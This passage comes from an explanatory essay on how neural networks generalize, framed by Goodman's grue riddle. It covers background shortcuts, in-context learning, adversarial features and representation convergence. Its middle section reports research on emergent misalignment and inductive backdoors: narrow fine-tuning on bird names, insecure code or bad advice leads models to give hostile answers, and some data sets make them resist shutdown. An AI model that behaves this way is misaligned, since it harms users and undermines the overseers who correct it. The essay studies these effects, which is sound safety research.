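Newer tests can also avoid the weakness of CounterAnimal. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) introduces a benchmark that shows each of 33 classes, from bullfrogs to dishwashers, on every background in the set, including water, snow, forest and desert. This makes a drop in accuracy from one background to another harder to attribute to the choice of photographs.

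Language models have similar problems. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that they rely partly on links between a sentence's grammatical form and its topic, so their accuracy falls when a familiar form appears with a different topic. The evidence is strongest for models whose fine-tuning data the researchers could inspect. They call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative and didn't test reasoning models. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) finds that associations in the training text can make a model repeat the same wrong answer with high confidence. Tests that look for low confidence or inconsistent answers miss these errors, and larger models still make them.

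Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are quite likely to do better on these particular tests, since larger models usually did better than smaller ones. But none of the published results from these experiments shows a model free of such shortcuts.

### When a general method replaces a list

The diversity of pretraining can also affect how a model learns from a prompt, which has little to do with separating examples. Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. A model might do this by recognizing a task from pretraining, or by using a method that also works on new tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied when a small transformer learns each approach.

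A task in their experiment is a list w of eight numbers. The transformer sees up to 16 examples, each with an input x, also a list of eight numbers, and an output y. The output is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in w and x, plus random noise. The transformer predicts each output from the examples before it. The researchers pretrained it on a fixed collection of M tasks, with new inputs and noise each time, and varied M.

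The best method for the pretraining tasks is to compare the examples with every task on the list. It averages the M tasks and gives task i a weight proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors of task i) / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The best method for new tasks is ridge regression, which finds the w that fits the examples while keeping its numbers small.

The list method and ridge regression can give very different estimates in a simpler case where each task is a single number w. Suppose pretraining contained only the tasks w = 1 and w = 3, and the model is then given four examples in which x is 1 and y is 5. With σ² = 0.25, the list method puts practically all its weight on 3, the nearest task in pretraining, however many more such examples follow. Ridge regression gives 20/4.25, or about 4.7, and gets closer to 5 with each additional example.

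With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the transformer behaved like the list method and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks increased, its predictions moved toward ridge regression. Training on more examples of the same tasks eventually made the transformer more like the list method if the number of tasks was below a threshold, which lay somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, more examples made it more like ridge regression, and it solved new tasks almost as well as possible.

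This differs from the case of the 400 images. Every pretraining example came from a task on the list, so the list method had the lowest expected training loss at every value of M, however much data those tasks supplied. Above the threshold, the transformer learned a method that did slightly worse in training and much better on new tasks. The researchers attribute this to an implicit preference in the training process. Perhaps a short general method becomes easier to learn than a very long list, although they showed that the transformer outperforms a list method that remembers the tasks imprecisely. Diversity seems to have worked here through the network's inductive bias, whereas separating examples count directly against the shortcut.

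The threshold depends on the network as well as the data. It was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks for a smaller transformer, and a penalty on large weights lowered it. It rose to about 2¹⁵ with 16 numbers per task and about 2¹⁶ with 32, although the space of possible tasks grows far faster. Raventós and colleagues are cautious about applying the result to language, because nobody knows how to divide a body of text into tasks and count them. Their new tasks also had the same form as the training tasks, and nothing in training only on straight-line relationships would lead a transformer to learn curved ones.

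### Removed, reduced or moved

Diverse data probably do not remove the ambiguity. Models trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images still depend on backgrounds, and a fivefold increase in unfiltered data barely changed this. No finite corpus could rule out every rival rule. For example, two rules that disagree about one image in ten billion would most likely agree on all 400 million of CLIP's training images.

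There is much better evidence that diversity reduces the problem for features that vary in the data. CLIP recognizes drawings far better than ImageNet models do, even when its training data contains no close matches. It also does fairly well on Waterbirds without any training on that dataset. In tests by Rubinstein and colleagues, a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 architecture scored 72.9 per cent on the worst combination of bird and background, and the larger model scored 83.6. Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, scored 60.0. The background still affects CLIP's accuracy, however. In a separate test, reported in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), a CLIP model recognized 88.3 per cent of water birds over water and 70.1 per cent over land.

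Another view is that broad pretraining shifts the ambiguity to correlations found throughout the corpus. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (Li, 2023) shows that models ranging from a ResNet-50 to large pretrained ones treat a watermark as a sign that a picture shows a carton. Adding a transparent watermark to ImageNet's test photographs lowered accuracy by 10.7 points on average, and by 26.7 points for the ResNet-50. Pretraining on more images did not stop models from relying on the watermark, presumably because watermarks and cartons also occur together elsewhere on the web.

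These last two views are compatible, and together they fit the results best. Broad data reduce the ambiguity about a feature only to the extent that the feature varies independently of the label. Fewer rules fit broad data, but those that remain may be harder to identify. A visitor to the gem laboratory could see that every emerald lay on a white tray, but nobody can look through 400 million images for every feature that happens to accompany a label.

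### Events after the corpus ends

No amount of data can rule out every rival rule. Let T be the date on which a corpus is complete. Any rule about the world has a grue-like rival that differs from it only about events after T, so the two have exactly the same training error. In the earlier arithmetic, the proportion of examples that separate them is zero, so the number of such examples is zero whether that proportion is multiplied by 400 million or 400 trillion.

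A network could follow the rival rule only if its inputs carried some sign of their date, as news articles and pictures of new cars do. A designer can make examples today and give them future dates. This is useful for a photograph of a polar bear, because people decide what "polar bear" means and the designer already knows the right label. But to write an article about an election in 2030, the designer has to invent the winner, and the invented result reflects the designer's expectations rather than evidence about the election.

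Collecting a new corpus after the election would settle that case, but not cases that arise after the new corpus is complete. Until that corpus is collected, a model trained on the whole web has no more evidence against such a rule than the gemologist has against grue.

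## Language models fine-tuned on narrow data

Pretraining also affects what a model learns afterwards from a much smaller data set. Betley, Cocola and colleagues tested this in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, published in December 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 on 208 short exchanges, going through the set three times. In each exchange, the user asked for the name of a bird species and the assistant gave a nineteenth-century name that is no longer used.

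The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the nineteenth century. It described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct only from 1876 to 1889. The researchers repeated selected experiments on several open models, so the effect isn't limited to GPT-4.1.

Other small data sets had similar effects. A model trained to use the German names of cities that are now in Poland or the Czech Republic behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Another, trained to name only Israeli foods when asked for a dish, gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. In that model, features related to Israel in general had become more active, but features related to Israeli food had not.

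### Rules that fit the bird names

Several rules fit all 208 answers equally well. They differ on questions that the training data did not include:

| Rule | "Name a bird species" | "How many states are in the US?" |
|---|---|---|
| Use old names for birds | old name | 50 |
| Write like an old book | old name | 50, in old-fashioned wording |
| It is the nineteenth century | old name | 38, or another number from that century |
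| It is the nineteenth century, but only in questions about birds | old name | 50 |

The answer 38 fits only the third rule, and even that rule is a loose summary, because the country had at most 30 states when the telegraph was new, in the 1840s. So Betley and colleagues don't claim that the model adopted one coherent character. They use "persona" for a set of behaviours that may share only the assumed century.

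Anyone could have written a training example that distinguished these rules, such as one in which the assistant is asked how many US states there are and answers 50. Adding more old bird names would not have distinguished them.

### Hypotheses that pretraining supplies

Betley and colleagues explain the result with Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a rule after training depends on two things:

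P(rule | data) ∝ P(data | rule) × P(rule).

The first factor rules out the model's original behaviour. If a modern assistant gave an outdated name one time in ten, it would give 208 in a row with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁸. But "it is the nineteenth century" and the version restricted to birds predict the training answers equally well, so the first factor is the same for both, and the choice between them depends on P(rule), the probability each had before fine-tuning.

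If the broad rule starts out 1,000 times as probable as the restricted one, a million more bird names would not change that ratio. Examples in which the assistant gives modern answers to other questions would lower it. If a nineteenth-century speaker would give such an answer one time in ten, three of these examples would make the two rules equally probable. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that actual fine-tuning resembles this calculation only roughly.

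The researchers suggest that pretraining had already made the broad rule more likely, because the pretraining text contains many nineteenth-century speakers, real and fictional, and none who adopts that century only when naming birds. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains why a model might learn about speakers. A speaker's traits and values persist from one document to the next, so inferring them makes the rest of the text easier to predict. On this hypothesis, a model learns many personas during pretraining, and fine-tuning can make an existing one dominant. The researchers also used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. This probably kept the model close to concepts it already had.

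There is some evidence that the broad rule is simpler for a network. Betley and colleagues cite experiments by Turner and others on models fine-tuned to give malicious medical advice. To perform equally well in training, a model that was malicious only about medicine needed a larger change to its weights than one malicious in general. Betley and colleagues propose the same test for the bird names.

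This explanation resembles Goodman's appeal to entrenchment. In the pretraining text, one sign of the nineteenth century is usually followed by others, so the model has had much practice projecting from one to the next. The restricted rule looks more like grue because it requires one behaviour under a condition and another otherwise. But a developer who wanted old bird names would presumably want the restricted rule, so the more familiar rule is the wrong one here.

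Betley and colleagues explained the result after finding it, and their explanation would also have fit other results. The web also contains many old books about birds, so a model that had learned only to write in their style would have been just as easy to explain. Betley and colleagues say that their account is not a prediction, and they offer no general theory of which data sets will have such effects.

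### Insecure code, and the same code for teaching

Jan Betley and another group of colleagues had reported a more worrying case in February 2025. They fine-tuned language models on programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated prompts, even ones as ordinary as "I am bored". The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

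A later experiment gives an idea of how large the effect is. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on the insecure code and tested them on 2,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. Another language model rated the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100. The average was 27.7, compared with 49.9 when the researchers instructed the original models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them.

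*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups emergent misalignment with goal misgeneralization, since in both cases a model generalizes in a way nobody intended. But unlike collecting the coin in CoinRun, writing insecure code was bad behaviour from the start, and the surprise was how far the bad behaviour spread.

The original study included two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so training on code was not enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on insecure code also did not produce it when the user in the training examples asked for such code for teaching. The assistant's answers still had the same kind of flaws, but the user had an innocent reason for requesting them.

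The teaching examples are still consistent with the rule "harm the user", because a malicious assistant would presumably also supply insecure code to a teacher who asked for it. Unlike insecure answers to ordinary requests, they also fit the assistant's existing rule, "give users what they ask for". Suppose an ordinary assistant writes insecure code for 1 in 100 ordinary requests and 99 in 100 teaching requests, while a malicious one always writes it. Ten insecure answers to ordinary requests multiply the odds that the assistant is malicious by 10²⁰, while ten to teaching requests multiply them by about 1.1. A model can therefore generalize differently from the same answer depending on the question.

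*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a training method. The developer puts a short instruction asking for the unwanted trait before the training examples, then leaves it out when the model is in use. Models trained this way showed much less of the unwanted traits, including emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model as a whole. The method requires the developer to name the trait in advance, and someone preparing a list of bird names would probably not think to include an instruction to answer as if it were the nineteenth century.

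If pretraining supplies ready-made characters, researchers might be able to find them inside the network. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, identified internal features that the researchers call "misaligned personas". Amplifying these features made a model's answers more misaligned, and suppressing them made the answers less so. One feature, which the researchers associated with a toxic character, had a particularly strong effect. They also found emergent misalignment after training on incorrect answers in other subjects, and reversed it by fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data.

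### How broad the change is

Li and colleagues dispute the idea that such models acquire a generally evil persona. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the training examples in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, prompts farther from the training data received less harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The researchers averaged the harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer.

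The format of the data mattered too. When Li and colleagues changed it, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as program code with the same recommendations, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5 per cent on average. They also tested whether different data sets produce misalignment through the same internal direction, a pattern of activation that researchers can remove. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 per cent. If all such models shared a single persona, removing the second direction would not have raised the rate.

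Their other argument against the persona explanation is weaker. When they told unmodified models to be evil, harmfulness hardly depended on distance, with an average correlation of −0.08. But the correlation varied widely between models. For one of the four, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, it was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning. An uneven effect can also be broad, and the prompts that received harmful answers were still not requests for code.

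Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found large differences between questions. They fine-tuned one model on the answers that readers of a public forum had rated highest for chemistry questions, and another on the answers rated lowest. The low-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the high-rated ones caused some. This is hard to explain as the model learning either a list of bad examples or an evil character, since good chemistry answers give no evidence of malice. Part of the effect may come from fine-tuning eroding the model's earlier safety training.

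Some reported findings depend on details of the data or the scoring. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to reverse it, and the model then resisted further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. These results cast doubt on how easily harmless data can reverse the effect, though the main experiments used only one model and don't show that recovery is always slow. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate of misalignment can change considerably when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. It also describes the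 cause of the broad generalization as still contested.

### When narrow training stays narrow

The context of training seems to matter well beyond the teaching example. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two open models on four behaviours, one of which was to mention goblins in every answer. Each model saw its training examples under one of 15 system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. The researchers then tested it under all the prompts. They define narrowness as

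Δ = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts,

leaving out prompts that ask for the behaviour. A model that mentions goblins in 90 per cent of answers under its training prompt and in 30 per cent elsewhere has a narrowness of 60 points.

Goblins spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but under some other prompts they stayed in the context where the model had learned them. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a default persona that influences the model's behaviour under every prompt. On their account, the effects of training spread when it changes this persona and stay more local when the training context is far from the default. Before training, they measured how far each prompt's internal representation was from that of the default prompt. Across the 120 fine-tuned models, those trained with prompts farther from the default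 tended to generalize more narrowly, with average correlations of 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other.

To test whether distance causes the difference, the researchers first trained a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would under the default. This reduced the distance from 0.022 to 0.001. When the model later learned to cheat on coding tasks under the playful prompt, narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero. Goblin narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. The researchers also trained three versions of the model to answer under the playful prompt as it would under another persona, using a different persona for each. This reduced the distance less, and goblin narrowness also fell less, to between 55.0 and 60.4. But the version that stayed farthest from the default had the lowest goblin narrowness of the three, so distance is probably not the only cause.

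Where in the network the learning takes place can also limit its spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one topic and measured how often they gave unsafe advice about others. The two rates followed an approximate line,

Φ⁻¹(rate on the other topic) = α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. With α = −1 and β = 0.5, for example, a model that is unsafe half the time on its training topic is unsafe 16 per cent of the time on the other. At 84 per cent on the training topic, the figure for the other topic rises to 31 per cent.

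Roughly the same line fitted models of different sizes and from different developers. Changing the learning rate or training for longer mostly moved models along the line, so they applied the behaviour less to new topics only when they also learned it less well. Training only the last three layers made the line flatter. When models trained on medical advice were tested on do-it-yourself advice, the slope β was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. But sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) spread almost completely to new topics whichever layers the researchers trained.

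Zhang and colleagues varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training, hoping to reach a narrower solution. They found no run that learned the training data as well as the others and behaved clearly better elsewhere.

### Predicting the rule in advance

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts whom the researchers surveyed before the 2025 results on insecure code appeared found the result highly unexpected. Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in three families of models, including a model with half a billion parameters, so it was not a rare accident.

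The lines found by Mukherjee and colleagues allow some prediction. When the researchers fitted a line to four models and applied it to the fifth, it typically explained about two thirds of the variation in unsafe advice and 94 per cent of the variation in sycophancy. But researchers must first choose the trait and the topics and measure them in other models. They can use the method to estimate how often a medical model will give dangerous advice about home repairs, but it would not have led them to ask a model trained on bird names about the telegraph.

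*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction more directly, using an automated search for small data sets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour elsewhere. The search found 6,575 of them for eight behaviours. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. Of the data sets that led a model to answer as if it were the nineteenth century, 85 per cent had the same effect on all five other models tested. The bird names are therefore probably one of many such data sets.

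The researchers then showed 64 of these data sets to 21 machine-learning researchers, who had to pick a behaviour that each one caused from the list of eight. Most data sets caused more than one of the behaviours, so a random guess would have been right half the time. The participants were right 63 per cent of the time, and a recent language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 86 per cent of the time. Much of the model's lead came from one answer, "resists shutdown", which was correct for 67 per cent of the data sets, so a person who always gave that answer would have done about as well as the participants. The search had favoured data sets whose effects were hard to guess, so ordinary training data may be easier to judge.

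Even so, the results show the limits of explaining generalization by prior knowledge. Pretraining makes some rules much easier to learn than others, which is why 208 bird names can change what a model says about inventions. But a large model has many such rules available, and nobody can list them or compare their strengths by reading the training examples. Some of the data sets that Ye and colleagues found did not produce the same effect when the researchers fine-tuned the same model on them again.

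## Predictive image features that people cannot see

People can see the trays in the gem laboratory and the grass behind a cow once they think to look, but image classifiers also use patterns that people cannot see. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. In a well-known case, an alteration too small for people to notice led a network to label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3 per cent confidence.

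Researchers at first blamed such errors on noise that the network had memorized from its training set. But an alteration designed to fool one network often fools others with different architectures and training sets, and often produces the same wrong label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the networks share these errors because they respond to patterns that do predict the labels.

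### Faint patterns and strong ones

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. If the two possible labels y are +1 and −1, a feature is useful when it correlates with the label. It is robust if it stays useful after an adversary has made the worst change δ within some fixed limit:

E[min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. For example, suppose a score based on ear shape averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. A second score, based on a faint pattern in the pixels, averages 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If both scores follow a bell curve, the sign of the ear score identifies the animal 84 per cent of the time and the sign of the faint score 99.4 per cent. Training that rewards only accuracy on unaltered photographs therefore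 favours the faint pattern. However, an adversary who can shift either score by 0.1 lowers the accuracy of the faint score to 0.6 per cent and that of the ear score to 82 per cent.

### Cats labelled "deer"

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The experiment had five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original photographs.
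2. Choose a target class for each training photograph.
3. Alter the photograph slightly so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Replace the photograph's label with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered photographs and test it on ordinary ones.

Each photograph consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1. The researchers limited the alteration to 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Spread evenly, this changes each value by about 0.009. A cat therefore still looks like a cat, although its label may now be "deer". They also ran the experiment on nine groups of animals from ImageNet. The table gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary test photographs, in per cent:

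| Training photographs | CIFAR-10 | Animals from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, with random target classes | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, with each class moved to the next | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising, because every label in that training set looks wrong to a person. Every cat is labelled "deer" and every deer is labelled "dog". Two rules fit these photographs. One uses the visible animal, so that anything that looks like a cat is labelled "deer". The other uses the hidden pattern that the alteration added. An ordinary photograph of a deer distinguishes the two rules, since the visible rule labels it "dog" and the hidden rule labels it "deer".

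The new network gave the correct label 43.7 per cent of the time, so it must often have followed the hidden rule. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, repeated the experiment with two other limits on the alteration. With one, the network followed the hidden rule on 33.2 per cent of test photographs and the visible rule on 27.3 per cent. With the other, it followed the hidden rule on 23.7 per cent and the visible rule on 40.4 per cent. Which rule the network follows more often therefore depends on how the researcher alters the images.

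The network was never trained on a correctly labelled deer. It could recognize one only because the altered cats shared a pattern with ordinary photographs of deer. The test photographs were new, so this pattern was not an accident of the training sample. Some features that people cannot see therefore predict labels in new data from the same source.

### Rebuilding the photographs without fragile features

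In their second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training photographs. They started with an adversarially trained network, which therefore relied less on those features. For each training photograph, they picked another at random and adjusted it until this network represented the two almost identically. They gave the adjusted photograph the first photograph's label. They then trained a new network on the adjusted photographs in the ordinary way. As a control, they also made a set of adjusted photographs using an ordinary network's representation.

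| Training of the CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy (%) | Under a small attack (%) | Under a larger attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original photographs | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |

The networks in the second and third rows had the same kind of training, but only the one in the second row is hard to fool. How easily a network is fooled therefore depends partly on the photographs it learns from. Losing useful features may explain some of the lower accuracy in the second row, but most of it may come from rebuilding the photographs, because the control lost almost as much. The last row is better evidence that doing without these features lowers accuracy, because its photographs were the originals.

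Even the gain in robustness is fragile. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested similar networks with a stronger set of attacks. Accuracy under attack was 19.5 per cent when training included random flips and crops of the photographs, and 8.2 per cent without them.

### Replies from 2019

The online journal *Distill* published several replies to the experiments, with responses from the original researchers. In one reply, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations had added faint traces of visible features as well as hidden ones. He trained a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features. After training on the photographs with random target classes, it scored 23.5 per cent on ordinary photographs, so visible features may explain part of that result. After training on the photographs whose classes had all moved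 by one, it scored 6.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing, so visible features do not seem to explain the second result.

Another reply suggested that the new network was merely copying the old one. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) points out that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one cannot be copying weights. It might be copying features, but that would help with new photographs only if the copied features predict the labels.

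Nakkiran showed that other adversarial examples contain no hidden predictive features. He altered each photograph to fool one network while ten others still classified it correctly. The alterations fooled that network 98.6 per cent of the time but led a newly trained network to the same wrong label only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for standard alterations. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these photographs, the new network gave the correct label for 2.5 per cent of ordinary test photographs and followed the visible rule on 75.9 per cent.

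He also trained a network to distinguish nearly black images from nearly white ones, with some of the training labels wrong. A simple rule could have withstood changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel, but changes of 0.01 fooled the network on almost every test image. The images had no hidden predictive pattern, and the network had become fragile by fitting the wrong labels.

Engstrom and colleagues accept both results and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their narrower claim, that standard attacks often exploit predictive features, still holds. Removing a network's other defects would therefore not make it safe from these attacks.

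### Natural to us and projectible

W. V. Quine's answer to Goodman gives a reason to trust the features that people can see. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* recounts Quine's 1969 argument that "green" strikes us as a natural predicate because evolution shaped our senses to respond to some properties and not others. Ancestors who could recognize useful similarities were more likely to survive and have children. Goodman had left open the possibility that the entrenchment of "green" was an accident of history. Quine attributed it to natural selection, which gives us some reason to expect our sense of similarity to work.

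The argument relies on evolutionary biology, which is itself a product of induction, so it can reassure only people who already trust science. It is also weak against strict grue, because if t is in the future, an ancestor who sorted fruit by whether it was grue would have picked the same fruit as one who sorted by whether it was green.

Buckner points out that even if evolution explains why some predicates seem natural to us, it doesn't follow that the others will fail. Quine himself expected mature sciences to gradually abandon our inborn sense of similarity and keep whatever predicates their most successful theories used. Buckner's "deeper riddle" is the possibility that non-robust features are predicates of this kind. They are projectible in the sense that they predict the labels of new photographs, yet nobody finds them natural.

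Buckner's main example is protein folding, in which a chain of amino acids takes on a three-dimensional shape. At its first international competition, the deep-learning system AlphaFold beat the best conventional models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that AlphaFold used patterns that span the whole chain and are too complicated for people to grasp. A science that relied on such patterns might predict and control more than ours does without improving people's understanding.

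### Lens flares and other artifacts

Researchers debating adversarial examples had mostly asked whether non-robust features are signal or noise. Buckner adds a third category, the artifact, which helps with prediction but comes partly from the way a device or method processes its input. For example, when a camera points near the sun, streaks of light called lens flares appear in the photograph. They reliably indicate where the sun is, and would in any new photograph taken with the same lens. But the streaks are not in the scene, and their appearance depends on the lens as much as on the sun.

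Real features and artifacts would both pass a held-out test, so successful prediction cannot separate them. Whether people can see a feature does not separate them either. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks plain to us, and those contrasts affect their choice of mates. The classification also depends on a person's purpose. If a film director adds lens flares deliberately, they are part of what the image is supposed to show rather than artifacts.

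Buckner proposes three ways to study these features. Researchers could classify them and identify which design choices produce each kind. They could check whether a feature still appears when they change the method, as sociologists compare the results of different kinds of survey. Or they could intervene on the feature and see whether anything else changes. For example, Buckner used to get a visual disturbance from migraine when cycling through a particular German forest, probably because of the flickering sunlight. The disturbance was a perfect sign of being in that forest on a sunny day, but taking medicine for it would not have changed the forest.

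### Changing the training objective

The study by Li and colleagues can serve as a test of the second kind. They trained networks on photographs that contained only robust or only non-robust features, using four methods. One method used labels. In the other three, the network learned its representation without labels, by learning to represent two altered versions of a photograph similarly, to fill in hidden parts of a photograph, or to remove added noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to each representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy of the same method trained on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

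Attacks also transferred poorly between training objectives, although they transferred well between architectures trained with labels. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training, not real features. This makes them look like what Buckner calls lens flares, which disappear when the photographer changes the lens.

But the comparison is uneven, because Li and colleagues kept each non-robust photograph within a distance of 0.5 of an unrelated photograph and set no such limit for the robust ones. The visible content of a non-robust photograph therefore usually had nothing to do with its label. Training without labels does little to make a network preserve a faint pattern in such a picture, even if the pattern would predict the label perfectly. The result shows that non-robust features matter mainly to networks that learn in a certain way.

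### Too many features in too little space

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that more of the cause of adversarial examples lies inside the network. A network may encode each feature as a direction in its representation. If it has more features than dimensions, a condition called superposition, the directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference stays small for ordinary images, which activate few features at a time, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 raises the target by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

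Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to fool, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. In real image classifiers, they could measure superposition only indirectly. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 were easier to decompose into separate features, which suggests less superposition. In the last stage of the network, images altered by a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images did. Nobody can yet directly change the amount of superposition in such a network, so Gorton and Lewis can't say how much of its vulnerability comes from superposition.

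On this account, the features that predict the labels may be ordinary, and an alteration looks like noise because it triggers many unrelated features at once. The noise-like pattern would then be partly an artifact of how the network stores features. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment worked because the alterations carried mixtures of useful features, but they did not repeat the experiment. Their explanation seems to require that the second network store its features in much the same way as the first. Ilyas and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They found that the architectures that learned most from one network's altered photographs were also the ones that its adversarial examples fooled most often. But this result fits Ilyas and colleagues' own account equally well.

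### How much these features resemble grue

Hardly anyone would choose to project either grue or a faint pattern in the pixels of a cat photograph. But we expect predictions based on grue to fail after t, while predictions based on non-robust features, such as the pixel pattern, remain correct for new photographs. Non-robust features are therefore more like the basic words of a foreign language whose speakers also make successful predictions. The experiments show this success only for photographs from the same collections as the training photographs.

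Nakkiran's criticism of the definition contains a closer counterpart to grue. He points out that for every robust feature f, there is a non-robust feature f′ that agrees with f on every image the data distribution produces and differs only on images outside the distribution, such as altered ones. Every data set therefore has non-robust features as defined, so Nakkiran considers the definition vacuous. The feature f′ has the same structure as grue and the reversed concepts in the no-free-lunch proof.

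Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, describes a related construction that mixes a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Such a mixture could satisfy the definition of a useful, non-robust feature without any hidden pattern in the data, but it cannot explain the relabelling experiment. If the features were only such mixtures, the alterations would have changed only the useless part. The new network would then have learned to connect the visible animal with the wrong label, and would have failed on ordinary photographs. The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found are therefore more than grue-like partners of visible features.

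Ordinary photographs in which both visible and hidden features predict the label still do not determine which features to use. A photograph of a cat, altered so that its hidden features predict another label, can distinguish between the two, and anyone can make one today. Adversarial training uses many such photographs, labelled "cat". That label comes from human judgement about which changes to a picture should matter. As with the group labels in Waterbirds, someone who only wanted to sort photographs like those in the original training set would have no reason to accept the lower accuracy that comes with adversarial training.

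## Whether different networks converge on one representation

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, which suggests that separately trained networks learn some of the same features. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue more broadly that as networks improve, their representations of the same items (the vectors of internal activations that encode them) grow more alike. They claim this happens even when the networks differ in architecture and training objective, and even when one learns from pictures and the other from text. They expect these representations to approach a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

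The hypothesis matters for Goodman's riddle because a network's architecture and input encoding act as its language, and learners with different basic predicates project different rules. If all good networks ended up with the same representation, they would share a language even if they had started with different ones.

### Counting shared neighbours

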